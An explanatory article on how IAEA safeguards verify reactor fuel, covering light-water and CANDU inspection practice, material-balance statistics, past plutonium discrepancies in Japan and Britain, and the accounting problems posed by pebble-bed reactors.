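# How nuclear safeguards work when reactor fuel cannot be counted: pebble-bed, molten salt, sealed-core and transportable reactors

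## What do nuclear inspectors count at an ordinary reactor?

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Fresh fuel for most reactors is uranium too dilute for a weapon, but in the core some of its uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a state could separate and use in a bomb. Nearly all power reactors now running use fuel assemblies, groups of metal rods that stay together from the factory to the spent fuel store, so inspectors verify the material by counting and identifying assemblies. Pebble-bed, molten salt, sealed-core and transportable reactors each disrupt this method in a different way.

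In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### What a state agrees to

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. They cover "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state. Source material means natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium; special fissionable material means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Ore still in the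 mine or the mill is exempt.

The state keeps a national system of accounts for its nuclear material, reports what it has and how the stock changes, and admits inspectors to check. It also supplies design information for each plant: the layout, the form and flow of the material, and the accounting procedures. Until 1992, a state could wait to supply this information until 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Under the revised rule, it must give early design information as soon as it decides to build. This duty still causes disputes. In November 2026, Iran had not admitted inspectors to one enrichment plant or shown them the design plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

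Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state. Counting fuel mainly helps detect diversion, but it also gives some protection against misuse of the reactor, such as irradiating unrecorded uranium.

Under the 1972 template, the IAEA's Board of Governors may report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, even without proof that any has. The Board reported Iran on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran had refused access to sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025, and the agency could not establish the status of the material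 there. A reactor whose fuel nobody can verify would therefore create a serious problem even in a state with nothing to hide.

The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. Three non-nuclear-weapon states that are parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty still lacked the comprehensive agreement it requires. India, Israel and Pakistan have narrower agreements that cover only specified material and facilities.

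The five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no treaty obligation to accept safeguards, but each has signed a voluntary offer agreement. The state lists civilian facilities, and the IAEA selects any it wishes to inspect. These inspections aim only to detect withdrawal of material from the selected facilities. The weapon states made the offers partly because other countries feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Garrett, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced Reactor Safeguards*, a study from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, noted that the IAEA was then applying safeguards at no American power reactor. They added that it might select a new American design to test an inspection method before the reactor is built abroad. Factories in weapon states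 that fuel reactors for export are also inspected only if the state lists them and the IAEA selects them.

### How much material, and how soon

Under the 1972 template, safeguards aim to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in a timely manner, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. To plan inspections, the IAEA had to define "significant" and "timely" numerically.

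A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For uranium enriched below 20% it is the amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for processing losses and differ from critical masses, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction. The timeliness goals are based on estimates of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal weapon components. The estimates assume that the state has already built every necessary plant, tested the processes and prepared the non-nuclear parts of the weapon.

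| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg plutonium | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more, unirradiated | 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

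For irradiated fuel, the goal equals the upper end of the estimated conversion time. For unirradiated plutonium, the goal is longer than the estimate, so a fast and fully prepared state could in principle finish conversion before the inspectors were due. The goals are best read as planning figures for inspections, and they don't guarantee that an alarm would come before conversion was complete.

Two rows of the table set the timing of inspections at an ordinary reactor: one year for low-enriched uranium and three months for the plutonium in irradiated fuel. A significant quantity of low-enriched uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235. At 4% enrichment, that means nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium, or about four assemblies from a typical large pressurised-water reactor. At just under 20%, the upper limit for HALEU (high-assay low-enriched uranium, which several new designs need), it means about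 380 kg. Plutonium builds up quickly. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (Bernstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2009) associates about four months of operation at the San Onofre plant in California with the production of some 80 kg of plutonium, or ten significant quantities.

### A year at a light-water reactor

Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. The procedure below follows Bernstein and colleagues' description of practice in 2009. *Molten Salt Reactor Safeguards*, an IAEA presentation (McComb, 2025), outlines the same main steps.

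Before the reactor starts, inspectors compare the design information with the plant as built, and they repeat the check every year. The IAEA uses this information to define a material balance area, a zone whose accounts cover all nuclear material that enters, leaves or is present. It also selects key measurement points, the places where inspectors count or measure material. At a light-water reactor, the whole plant commonly forms one area, and the fresh fuel store, the core and the spent fuel pool are the main points for taking inventory.

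Fresh assemblies arrive from the factory with serial numbers. Inspectors match these numbers against the factory's shipping records and count the assemblies in the store. They then pick some at random, under a statistical sampling plan, and hold a radiation detector to them. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays with an energy of 185 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and a peak at that energy confirms the assembly contains uranium. Inspectors use this test, the simplest form of non-destructive assay, to detect dummy assemblies.

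Inspectors next check the fuel in the core. A light-water reactor has to shut down to refuel, and operators usually open the vessel no more than once a year. While it is open and the fuel is under water, inspectors lower a camera and read the serial numbers on the fuel assemblies. This is part of the annual physical inventory verification, a check of all the nuclear material on the site. After verifying the core, inspectors seal certain hatches and canals around the reactor pool and leave surveillance cameras running.

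Inspectors cannot see the fuel while the reactor operates, but they don't need to, because the operator could not take out an assembly without stopping the reactor, lifting the lid and moving the fuel through spaces that the IAEA has sealed or has under camera. These measures, called containment and surveillance, are meant to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that verified material has stayed where it was. If the record is broken, inspectors have to check the material again. When IAEA head Rafael Grossi spoke in June 2026 about returning to Iran, the first goal he named was to check whether the agency's seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any was missing, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*.

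Spent assemblies move underwater to the storage pool. Bernstein and colleagues consider them the most attractive target for a state, because they hold the most plutonium and lie outside the reactor. Their radiation makes the surrounding water glow faintly blue, and inspectors look down into the pool through a device tuned to this Cherenkov light. Old or lightly used fuel may glow too weakly, so inspectors check it with a detector that picks up the 662 keV gamma rays of caesium-137, a fission product. Cameras then monitor the pool, and at some plants inspectors also seal the cover plates above it.

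Inspectors return every three months for an interim verification to meet the goal for plutonium. If the seals are intact and the cameras have worked without interruption, they do not need to examine each assembly again. At a pool without such equipment, they must verify all the spent fuel again on every visit. When spent fuel leaves for dry storage or another site, they may make an extra trip to check the fuel and the casks' serial numbers.

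This timetable describes safeguards at full intensity. The IAEA can scale back some measures in states where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities, so practice varies between countries.

### Why counting is enough

The IAEA's glossary classes most reactors as item facilities, where all the nuclear material stays in identifiable units that are not altered there. In a bulk handling facility, such as a fuel factory or a reprocessing plant, the material is loose and takes the form of powder, liquid, gas or small pieces that are not individually identified. Uranium pellets are bulk material until the fuel factory puts them into a numbered assembly, which is an item.

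The factory therefore measures how much uranium goes into each assembly, and inspectors at the reactor only have to confirm that the assembly is genuine and present. Under the 1972 template, the IAEA is to state the material unaccounted for (the difference between recorded and measured stock) in each material balance area. If every assembly is in place and intact, that difference should be zero.

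The operator calculates the plutonium in a spent assembly from the reactor's power history and the fuel's time in the core, and nobody routinely measures it for the accounts. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the IAEA does not measure power independently at light-water reactors, because the instruments proved intrusive, costly and of little benefit compared with seals and cameras. The agency can test the operator's declarations only for internal consistency. Inspectors can accept this weakness when they count assemblies, because an assembly that nobody has moved or opened still contains its plutonium, even if the calculated figure is a few per cent out.

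Because the fuel comes in discrete assemblies, an inspector with an underwater camera can notice a single missing one. As a rough comparison, Bernstein and colleagues proposed detectors that estimate the contents of a whole core from outside by registering antineutrinos, particles that fission produces in great numbers. At the time, such a detector on its own could register a change of roughly 50 kg of plutonium, about six significant quantities, within the three-month goal, and only at one standard deviation, a weak level of statistical confidence. They expected the detectors to improve and proposed them as a supplement.

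The physical form of the fuel makes it much easier to count and track. A large pressurised-water core holds about 200 assemblies or fewer, so inspectors can check them all in one outage. Each assembly has a serial number, is several metres long and needs a crane to move. After irradiation it is so radioactive that the operator must handle it under water or behind heavy shielding, which makes removal slow and visible to a camera. The radiation also lets an inspector confirm from a distance that the object in the rack is spent fuel.

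An operator could still deceive inspectors who only counted the fuel. The glossary lists concealment methods that inspectors have to anticipate, including false records, tampering with seals or cameras, dummy assemblies, and fuel borrowed from another site for the inspection. Inspectors therefore also check serial numbers, measure radiation and use surveillance.

### The CANDU reactor, refuelled while running

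The CANDU, a Canadian design that uses natural uranium and heavy water, falls between the light-water reactor and the newer designs. Its fuel consists of short bundles in horizontal channels, and almost every day machines push new bundles in and old ones out while the reactor runs. The vessel never opens for a yearly inspection, and a seal on the core would be useless because fuel leaves it so often.

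The IAEA relies instead on permanently installed instruments. A core discharge monitor continuously records radiation near the reactor face. *Progress in the Safeguards Approaches for the Molten Salt Reactors* (Chirayath, 2019) shows the monitor's signal during one refuelling. The signal peaks when the channel's end plug is removed, again when the radiation shield behind it is removed, and four more times as eight spent bundles come out in pairs. Bundle counters then register the fuel on its way to the storage bay. Where necessary, other monitors cover the remaining openings in the reactor vault so that fuel cannot leave unrecorded by another route. Cameras monitor the bay, and at some stations the bundles go into containers that the inspectors seal.

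At a light-water reactor, inspectors see the fuel in the core and then use seals to show whether it has been disturbed. At a CANDU, they infer what is in the core from a record of all the fuel that has entered and left. The instruments must run without interruption, because inspectors could not detect a missed discharge by looking at the core later. Each bundle must also stay intact, so that every pass by a detector counts as exactly one bundle.

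### Diversion by a state and theft by an individual

National regulators also require reactor operators to keep track of nuclear material, often with the same records and similar instruments, but for a different purpose. Garrett and colleagues compare this system, known as material control and accounting, with IAEA safeguards. Material control and accounting, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees in the United States, is meant to detect loss, or theft by an employee or an outside group. The operator and the government are on the same side. The IAEA has to assume that the state itself may be taking the material, with the full cooperation of the plant's staff.

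The IAEA does not accept guards, locked doors or rules that two people must always work together as evidence, because a state that wanted to divert material would control all of them. The agency needs its own seals, cameras and measurements. At American power reactors, the accepted way to control material is to check the fuel against serial numbers once a year, typically without measuring its radiation. At a similar plant abroad, IAEA inspectors would measure the radiation from some of the fuel.

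National regulators and the IAEA also handle discrepancies differently. A regulator wants to know quickly which room the material left, so that guards can respond, and it can withdraw the operator's licence. The IAEA does not search for missing material inside a plant, which is one reason its material balance areas may be larger than a national system's. Its sanction is to report the state to other governments.

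An operator's fuel counter may be good enough for a regulator but not for the IAEA. Garrett and colleagues explain that the IAEA would first need assurance that nobody could alter the signal. It could get this, for instance, by taking a separate encrypted copy of the signal from inside a tamper-indicating enclosure. Much of the American laboratory work on new reactors concerns theft, and its results apply to diversion by a state only after a check of this kind.

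### The assumptions that newer designs break

Inspectors cannot assume that a pebble-bed reactor's fuel comes in a manageable number of individually identified pieces, because the core holds hundreds of thousands of near-identical pebbles. In a molten salt reactor with liquid fuel, there is no intact object to count, and the fuel's composition changes as it circulates. A sealed core is not opened regularly, so inspectors lose those chances to read serial numbers. Even a floating reactor that its operator does refuel may run for up to ten years between loadings, according to *Features of applying safeguards* (Dushev, 2023). Inspectors also cannot assume that a transportable reactor will still be where they last verified it.

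## How do inspectors verify material they cannot count?

At enrichment plants, fuel factories and reprocessing plants, where the material is loose, inspectors check a measured balance. The operator weighs or samples everything that enters and leaves a material balance area and, usually once a year, measures everything inside it. These figures give the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

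Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 990 kg and finds 52 kg when it takes stock. The books show 60 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. According to the US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, some MUF is normal with loose material because no measurement is exact. A state may have taken the 8 kg, but the scales may also be slightly off, or the plutonium may be stuck inside a pipe.

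The operator draws up this balance, and inspectors take their own measurements to look for falsified entries. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, compared inspectors to bank examiners in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990). He pointed out that they have little reason to look for a falsification of 8 kg if the uncertainty in an unfalsified balance is much larger than that. American regulators call the gap in the balance the inventory difference and use it to look for theft, which is the subject of *Domestic MC&A Recommendations for Liquid-Fueled MSRs* (Dion and Hogue, 2022).

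### How large a loss must be before it shows

Each of the four terms in the balance has a measurement error. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, as Chirayath sets out:

(sigma-MUF)² = (error in beginning inventory)² + (error in receipts)² + (error in shipments)² + (error in ending inventory)²

Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation that MUF would have from these errors alone, with no material missing. If the plant in the example measures its 1,000 kg of receipts to 1% and everything else perfectly, sigma-MUF is 10 kg. If it also measures its shipments to 1%, sigma-MUF rises to about 14 kg rather than 20 kg, because independent errors sometimes cancel.

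To decide when a MUF should raise an alarm, inspectors choose how many false alarms they will tolerate, usually 5%, and how often they want to catch a real loss, usually 95%. Measurement errors roughly follow a bell curve, in which 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. A 5% false alarm rate therefore puts the alarm threshold at 1.645 sigma-MUF.

When material really is missing, the measured MUF scatters around the true loss. A loss exactly equal to the threshold would trigger the alarm only half the time. To trigger it 95% of the time, the loss must lie another 1.645 sigma-MUF above the threshold:

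reliably detectable loss = 1.645 sigma-MUF + 1.645 sigma-MUF ≈ 3.3 sigma-MUF

With a sigma-MUF of 10 kg, inspectors can reliably detect only losses of about 33 kg or more, which is about four significant quantities. They would detect a loss of 8 kg about one time in five. To detect 8 kg reliably, they need a sigma-MUF of about 2.4 kg, which is a total error of about 0.25 per cent on 1,000 kg of plutonium.

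Measuring more often helps only with random errors, which change from one measurement to the next. A systematic error, such as one from a badly calibrated scale, pushes every result the same way. Suppose the 1,000 kg arrives in 100 batches of 10 kg, each measured with a random error of 1%, or 0.1 kg. Many of these errors cancel, so the error in the total is 0.1 kg times the square root of 100, or 1 kg. If the 1% error is systematic, the 100 errors of 0.1 kg add up to 10 kg, and measuring a thousand smaller batches would give the same total error. An operator who added up the contents of hundreds of thousands of fuel pebbles would face the same problem.

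Systematic errors often come from details of the plant that nobody has noticed. In *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, a review of IAEA experience at reprocessing plants, Ehinger and Johnson (2009) give an example from the small WAK plant in Karlsruhe, Germany. The operator filtered samples of dissolved fuel before analysing them, so the laboratory never measured the plutonium in undissolved particles. The amounts were small, but the error was in the same direction for every filtered sample.

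Sigma-MUF is itself an estimate. Bonner et al. (2017) explain that safeguards conclusions usually rest on estimates of the random and systematic error of each measurement method. Ehinger and Johnson describe the lack of reliable error figures from the operator as a major problem at the reprocessing plant in Tokai, Japan. An operator that overstated its errors would raise the alarm threshold and make a real loss easier to hide. The IAEA therefore publishes its own figures for the accuracy each method should achieve, most recently in its *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

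### Miller's calculation for a large reprocessing plant

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the detection rule to the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. He assumed one balance a year and a measurement error of 1%, the IAEA's expected value for reprocessing plants. The smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities (recounted in Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

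The IAEA had in effect conceded the point by using a looser standard alongside its 8 kg goal. This standard was based on what measurements could achieve, and Lovett put it at 250 kg for a plant of this size. According to Lovett, the agency decided in the mid-1980s not to tighten the figure as instruments improved, because that would penalise operators who measured well. It later dropped the standard. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of reprocessing, notes that the 1991 inspection criteria do not include it.

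Lovett agreed that safeguards at reprocessing plants were ineffective in 1990 but thought they could be made effective, and blamed politics more than technology. One remedy was to reduce measurement errors to nearer 0.3%. The other was near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator uses the volume and concentration of the liquid in the plant's tanks to draw up a balance every few days without stopping the plant. The table compares Miller's result with the estimates Lovett gave for a plant of similar size, including two by the analysts Gupta and Bicking.

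| Method | Assumed error | Detectable loss of plutonium | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One balance a year (Miller) | 1% | 246 kg | 31 |
| One balance a year (Lovett) | 0.3% | 75 kg | 9 |
| Frequent balances, loss spread over a year (Gupta and Bicking) | 1% | 24 kg | 3 |
| Frequent balances, loss within one week (Gupta and Bicking) | 1% | 18 kg | 2 |
| IAEA goal | – | 8 kg | 1 |

Frequent balances help because less material passes through the plant between them, so the same percentage error amounts to fewer kilograms. They also give statisticians a series of MUFs to study. The test Lovett favoured adds up successive MUFs and looks for a change in the trend. It should work well against a state that starts diverting after years of honest operation, but a steady loss that began on the plant's first day would be harder to tell from ordinary measurement bias.

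The improvement has a limit, because every balance includes two measurements of all the material inside the plant, and the errors in those measurements do not shrink when the period is shorter. In a molten salt reactor, nearly all the fuel is inside the plant. Miller, too, thought weekly balances could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity. Lyman objects that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning, so operators would have to rely on less accurate measurements of material in process.

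Lyman's main evidence is a leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant whose operator had described its near-real-time accountancy as fully operational in 2001. A broken feed pipe to an accounting tank spilled 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 190 kg of plutonium, onto the floor of a sealed cell. Nobody noticed for eight months. The plant's safeguards staff raised the first warning in March 2005, when the measured input fell short of the amount expected from the spent fuel, and the operator confirmed the leak a month later. The accountants found the loss before the safety instruments did, but it was more than 20 significant quantities, and the timeliness goal for separated plutonium is one month.

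### Two discrepancies at Tokai

Japan has two plants at Tokai where large amounts of plutonium seemed to be missing, and the causes were different.

The first case concerned a factory that made fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. Soon after it opened in 1988, the operator, the government-funded Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation, found powder sticking to the insides of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. Material that stays in equipment after the operator has emptied it for stocktaking is called holdup. Unmeasured holdup appears as a loss in the material balance and can grow year after year.

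By 1994 the discrepancy had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. In May, *Japan's missing plutonium* (The Independent, 1994) reported that the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group, wanted the United States to seek the plant's closure. According to WISE International, a company spokesman said, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck." Japanese officials replied that they knew where the material was and that IAEA inspectors had verified the residues in April.

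The officials may well have been right about most of the missing plutonium. The operator had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory to build detectors that measured the holdup through the glovebox walls, but Lyman puts their uncertainty at about 15%. On 69 kg, that is about 10 kg, so even if the detectors found the full amount, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The agency wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the powder. The operator resisted until the dispute became public, then shut the plant, cleaned out or replaced the equipment and installed better detectors, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the discrepancy was below 10 kg. That could still be more than one significant quantity, but nearly all the missing plutonium was in the plant.

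Inspectors faced a similar problem with scrap at Tokai. According to press reports in the mid-1990s, decades of fuel research and production had left scrap containing 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of the scrap was damp or impure, which caused errors of 10 to 50% in the neutron measurements. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme in which the operator would make the scrap uniform enough to sample. Lyman found no public account of the result.

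The second case was at the Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The shortfall was about 3% of the plutonium the plant should have received. It was a shipper-receiver difference, the gap between what reactor operators reported sending and what the plant measured.

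In April 2003 the government accounted for most of it, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported:

- 106 kg had gone into highly radioactive liquid waste
- 29 kg had decayed radioactively in storage
- 12 kg had probably stayed in the empty fuel tubes
- 59 kg remained unexplained

The science ministry blamed a computational error and the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium forms in a reactor. It ruled out theft or loss and said the IAEA had endorsed its findings. The IAEA had already said in January that it remained confident nobody had diverted material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks, and it expected the corrected amounts to match its own data. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the new figures so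 precisely, because plutonium in waste and fuel tubes is hard to measure.

No public evidence suggests that Japan diverted any plutonium. The unexplained 59 kg averages little more than 2 kg a year. The plant extracted about 270 kg of plutonium in an average year, so an annual balance with a 1% error would reliably detect only losses of about 9 kg or more. A state could in principle have gradually taken seven significant quantities over 25 years without triggering an alarm in any year.

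Inspectors at a light-water reactor do not have to measure the plutonium in spent fuel, because they can leave it as a calculated figure. At Tokai, that figure became an entry in a bulk balance, and Ehinger and Johnson report that studies of the data found a different bias for each type of reactor. The IAEA's later method for evaluating these differences leaves out the reactor's figures and compares data from the fuel factory with data from the reprocessing plant.

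### What the IAEA added to the balance

Even a perfect material balance covers only declared material. An operator could feed undeclared uranium through an enrichment plant, or rearrange the machines to make weapon-grade uranium, and the accounts would still balance. Between 1981 and 1983, six countries with an interest in centrifuge enrichment worked on this problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. David Swindle, a technical adviser to the project, described the result in the same American Physical Society issue. At plants up to a standard large size, inspectors would make four to twelve unannounced visits a year to the halls where the centrifuges run. The operator would have two hours to let them in, which the negotiators judged was enough time to cover commercial secrets but too little to remove all evidence of misuse. Inside, they would look for altered pipework and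 measure radiation from the main pipes to check that the gas contained less than 20% uranium-235.

At Rokkasho the IAEA used the same idea on a much larger scale. Ehinger and Johnson, who support the safeguards system, reach the same conclusion as Miller. They state that planners "always recognized" that measurements alone could not statistically detect the diversion of one significant quantity from a commercial reprocessing plant, or misuse of the plant. The IAEA therefore also gathered other evidence that Rokkasho was operating as declared.

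Much of this evidence comes from monitoring the liquid in the tanks. Air bubbles through a tube that reaches down into each tank, and the pressure needed to push the air out gives the depth and density of the liquid. Inspectors have their own pressure gauges on the twelve most important vessels, which measured volume to within 0.05% during commissioning. They take a copy of the operator's signal from another 80. Software compares each filling and emptying with the expected pattern and checks that the volume leaving one tank arrives in the next. Inspectors should therefore see an unrecorded transfer of liquid at once, without waiting for the next balance.

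Inspectors also verify the material in process about every ten days. They choose a moment when most of the plutonium is in calibrated tanks, because they can only estimate the amount in pipes, pumps and evaporators. To improve these estimates, the operator built scale models of the extraction columns and the plutonium evaporator. Where the plant turns plutonium solution into oxide powder, 142 neutron detectors on the gloveboxes track the powder and measure holdup, which caused the trouble at the Tokai fuel factory. Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Inspectors can also make short-notice visits and analyse samples in an on-site laboratory.

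Ehinger and Johnson report that solution monitoring had already proved valuable at Tokai, even with equipment fitted years after the plant was built. At Rokkasho, the system was built in from the start but still had a fault. Protective sheaths around the tubes in the main input tank trapped air and distorted the pressure readings, causing a systematic error in the plant's first accurate measurement of dissolved fuel. Tests revealed the fault before the plant handled spent fuel, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost.

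Other weaknesses remained. The sampling equipment could not sample many tanks at once, which made it hard to measure the whole inventory at one moment or to take surprise samples. Most instruments originally had little or no protection against tampering, and adding it was expensive. Inspectors also spent a lot of time reviewing camera footage. To estimate the plutonium left in the fuel tubes, inspectors count neutrons from curium, another element formed in the fuel, and assume that the ratio of curium to plutonium is the same as in the dissolved fuel. Specialists were still debating that assumption in 2009.

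Ehinger and Johnson give accuracies for individual instruments but no probability that the whole system would detect the loss of 8 kg. The extra evidence makes diversion harder, since a state would have to deceive several independent instruments, but inspectors cannot simply enter it into the formula for sigma-MUF. As of 2005, Lyman had seen no report claiming that Rokkasho could meet the IAEA's detection goals. He also quotes the system's designers, who called "open and full cooperation" between the agency, the state and the operator the most important factor in their success. Inspectors could not count on such cooperation from a state that intended to divert plutonium.

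Inspectors have so far used the system at Rokkasho only during tests. The tests with real spent fuel took place in 2006–2008, according to *Rokkasho redux* (Suzuki, 2023). Problems with a furnace for radioactive waste halted test operations for about three and a half years, according to *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (Adnkronos, 2026). The plant was still unfinished in September 2026 (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026). The operator currently plans to extract the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal year 2027 and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026). With a 1% error, one annual balance on 3.2 tonnes would reliably reveal only losses above about 105 kg. To detect smaller losses,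 inspectors will depend on the ten-day balances and the monitoring.

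## Can a pebble-bed reactor be safeguarded by counting its pebbles?

The fuel in a pebble-bed reactor consists of graphite pebbles about the size of tennis balls, each containing a few grams of uranium. A machine can count them because they are solid, unlike the solutions in a reprocessing plant. But a large core holds hundreds of thousands of pebbles, which look alike and circulate through the plant for decades. Specialists therefore disagree on whether inspectors should treat pebbles as items to count or as bulk material to measure.

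Much of the debate concerns the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor (PBMR), a helium-cooled design that PBMR (Pty) Ltd developed in South Africa from earlier German and American work. South Africa abandoned the project in 2010 without building a reactor. Researchers still use the design as an example because its data are public. *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting for Pebble Bed Reactors* (Kovacic, Gibbs and colleagues, 2023), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, uses it for that reason.

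### The path of a pebble

*Pebble Bed Modular Reactor Safeguards* (Boyer, Beddingfield and colleagues, 2010) describes the larger, 400-megawatt (thermal) version of the PBMR. Fresh fuel arrives in drums of up to 1,000 pebbles. Each pebble is 6 cm across, weighs about 200 g and contains 9 g of uranium enriched to 9.6%. The uranium is in TRISO particles, which are tiny kernels coated in layers of carbon and ceramic.

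The core holds about 452,000 pebbles. The operator adds about 500 fresh ones a day at the top, and the pebbles sink slowly until they drop out through chutes at the bottom. A machine then lines them up in single file and removes any that are broken or too small. A radiation detector distinguishes fuel pebbles from plain graphite ones, which fill about half the core when the reactor first starts. A pneumatic tube then carries each fuel pebble back to the top of the reactor, where another instrument estimates its burnup, the energy drawn from its fuel so far.

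If the fuel still has useful life, the pebble returns to the core. About 2,900 pebbles circulate this way each day, or one every 30 seconds. A pebble makes six passes on average, and the core size and feed rate imply that it spends about two and a half years in the reactor. It then drops into one of ten spent fuel bins, each with room for about 620,000 pebbles. At 500 pebbles a day, a bin takes nearly three and a half years to fill. The radiation around the bins is too strong for people to enter the area.

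Pebbles can also leave the loop for a store of broken fuel, a store of graphite pebbles, or a shielded cell where the operator examines samples, and each exit is a possible route for diversion. *Guidance for High Temperature Gas Reactors (HTGRs) with Pebble Fuel* (Durst, 2012) lists six places where inspectors would verify stocks and nine where they would verify transfers. Many of the transfer pipes are hidden below the floor. An accurate counter would be of little use if the operator could add a pipe that bypassed it, so inspectors have to check the pipework during construction and need a way to check it again once it is radioactive.

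### How many pebbles make a significant quantity?

Pebbles have no serial numbers, and each contains little nuclear material. A fresh pebble has 0.864 g of uranium-235, so one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium is about 86,800 pebbles. Boyer and colleagues give two figures in the same paper for a significant quantity of plutonium, 66,700 spent pebbles with 0.12 g of plutonium each and 52,000 with 0.154 g each.

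Moses and Ehinger (2010) give the main explanation in *Supplemental Report on Nuclear Safeguards Considerations for the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor*. They compared the designer's calculations with those of Idaho National Laboratory, the source of the 52,000 figure. Idaho had not stated the burnup it assumed, but Moses and Ehinger inferred about 113 gigawatt-days per tonne (GWd/t) from its uranium and plutonium totals. The designer's target was 90.8 GWd/t. Idaho's calculation in effect assumed that each pebble passed through the core seven and a half times, and plutonium builds up with each pass.

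| Calculation | Burnup (GWd/t) | Plutonium per spent pebble | Spent pebbles per significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses and Ehinger, after six passes | 90.8 | 0.115 g | 69,600 |
| Kovacic and colleagues | 90 | 0.124 g | 64,400 |
| Idaho, as Boyer and colleagues tabulate it | about 113 | 0.154 g | 52,000 |

The extra burnup accounts for only a small part of the gap. When Moses and Ehinger extended the designer's results to Idaho's burnup, they got about 0.120 g of plutonium. They thought Idaho's result looked too high, although they gave it as about 0.14 g rather than 0.154 g. Most of the spread therefore comes from differences between computer models. Even at nearly the same burnup, Oak Ridge's newer model, which follows pebbles along different paths through the core, gives about 8% more plutonium than the designer's target case.

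In a full bin, which contains 77 kg of plutonium by Oak Ridge's figure, an 8% difference is about 6 kg. Even a perfect count of the pebbles would leave this uncertainty, because a count does not measure how much plutonium each one contains. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty only by measuring spent pebbles or by testing the models against chemical analysis of samples.

By any of these figures, a state would have to take tens of thousands of pebbles. Moses and Ehinger calculate that 69,565 spent pebbles weigh 13.9 tonnes and fill about 19 cubic metres. Two or three fuel assemblies from a light-water reactor contain the same amount of plutonium. Durst concludes that safeguards at a pebble-bed reactor should aim to detect the removal of thousands of pebbles and need not track each one.

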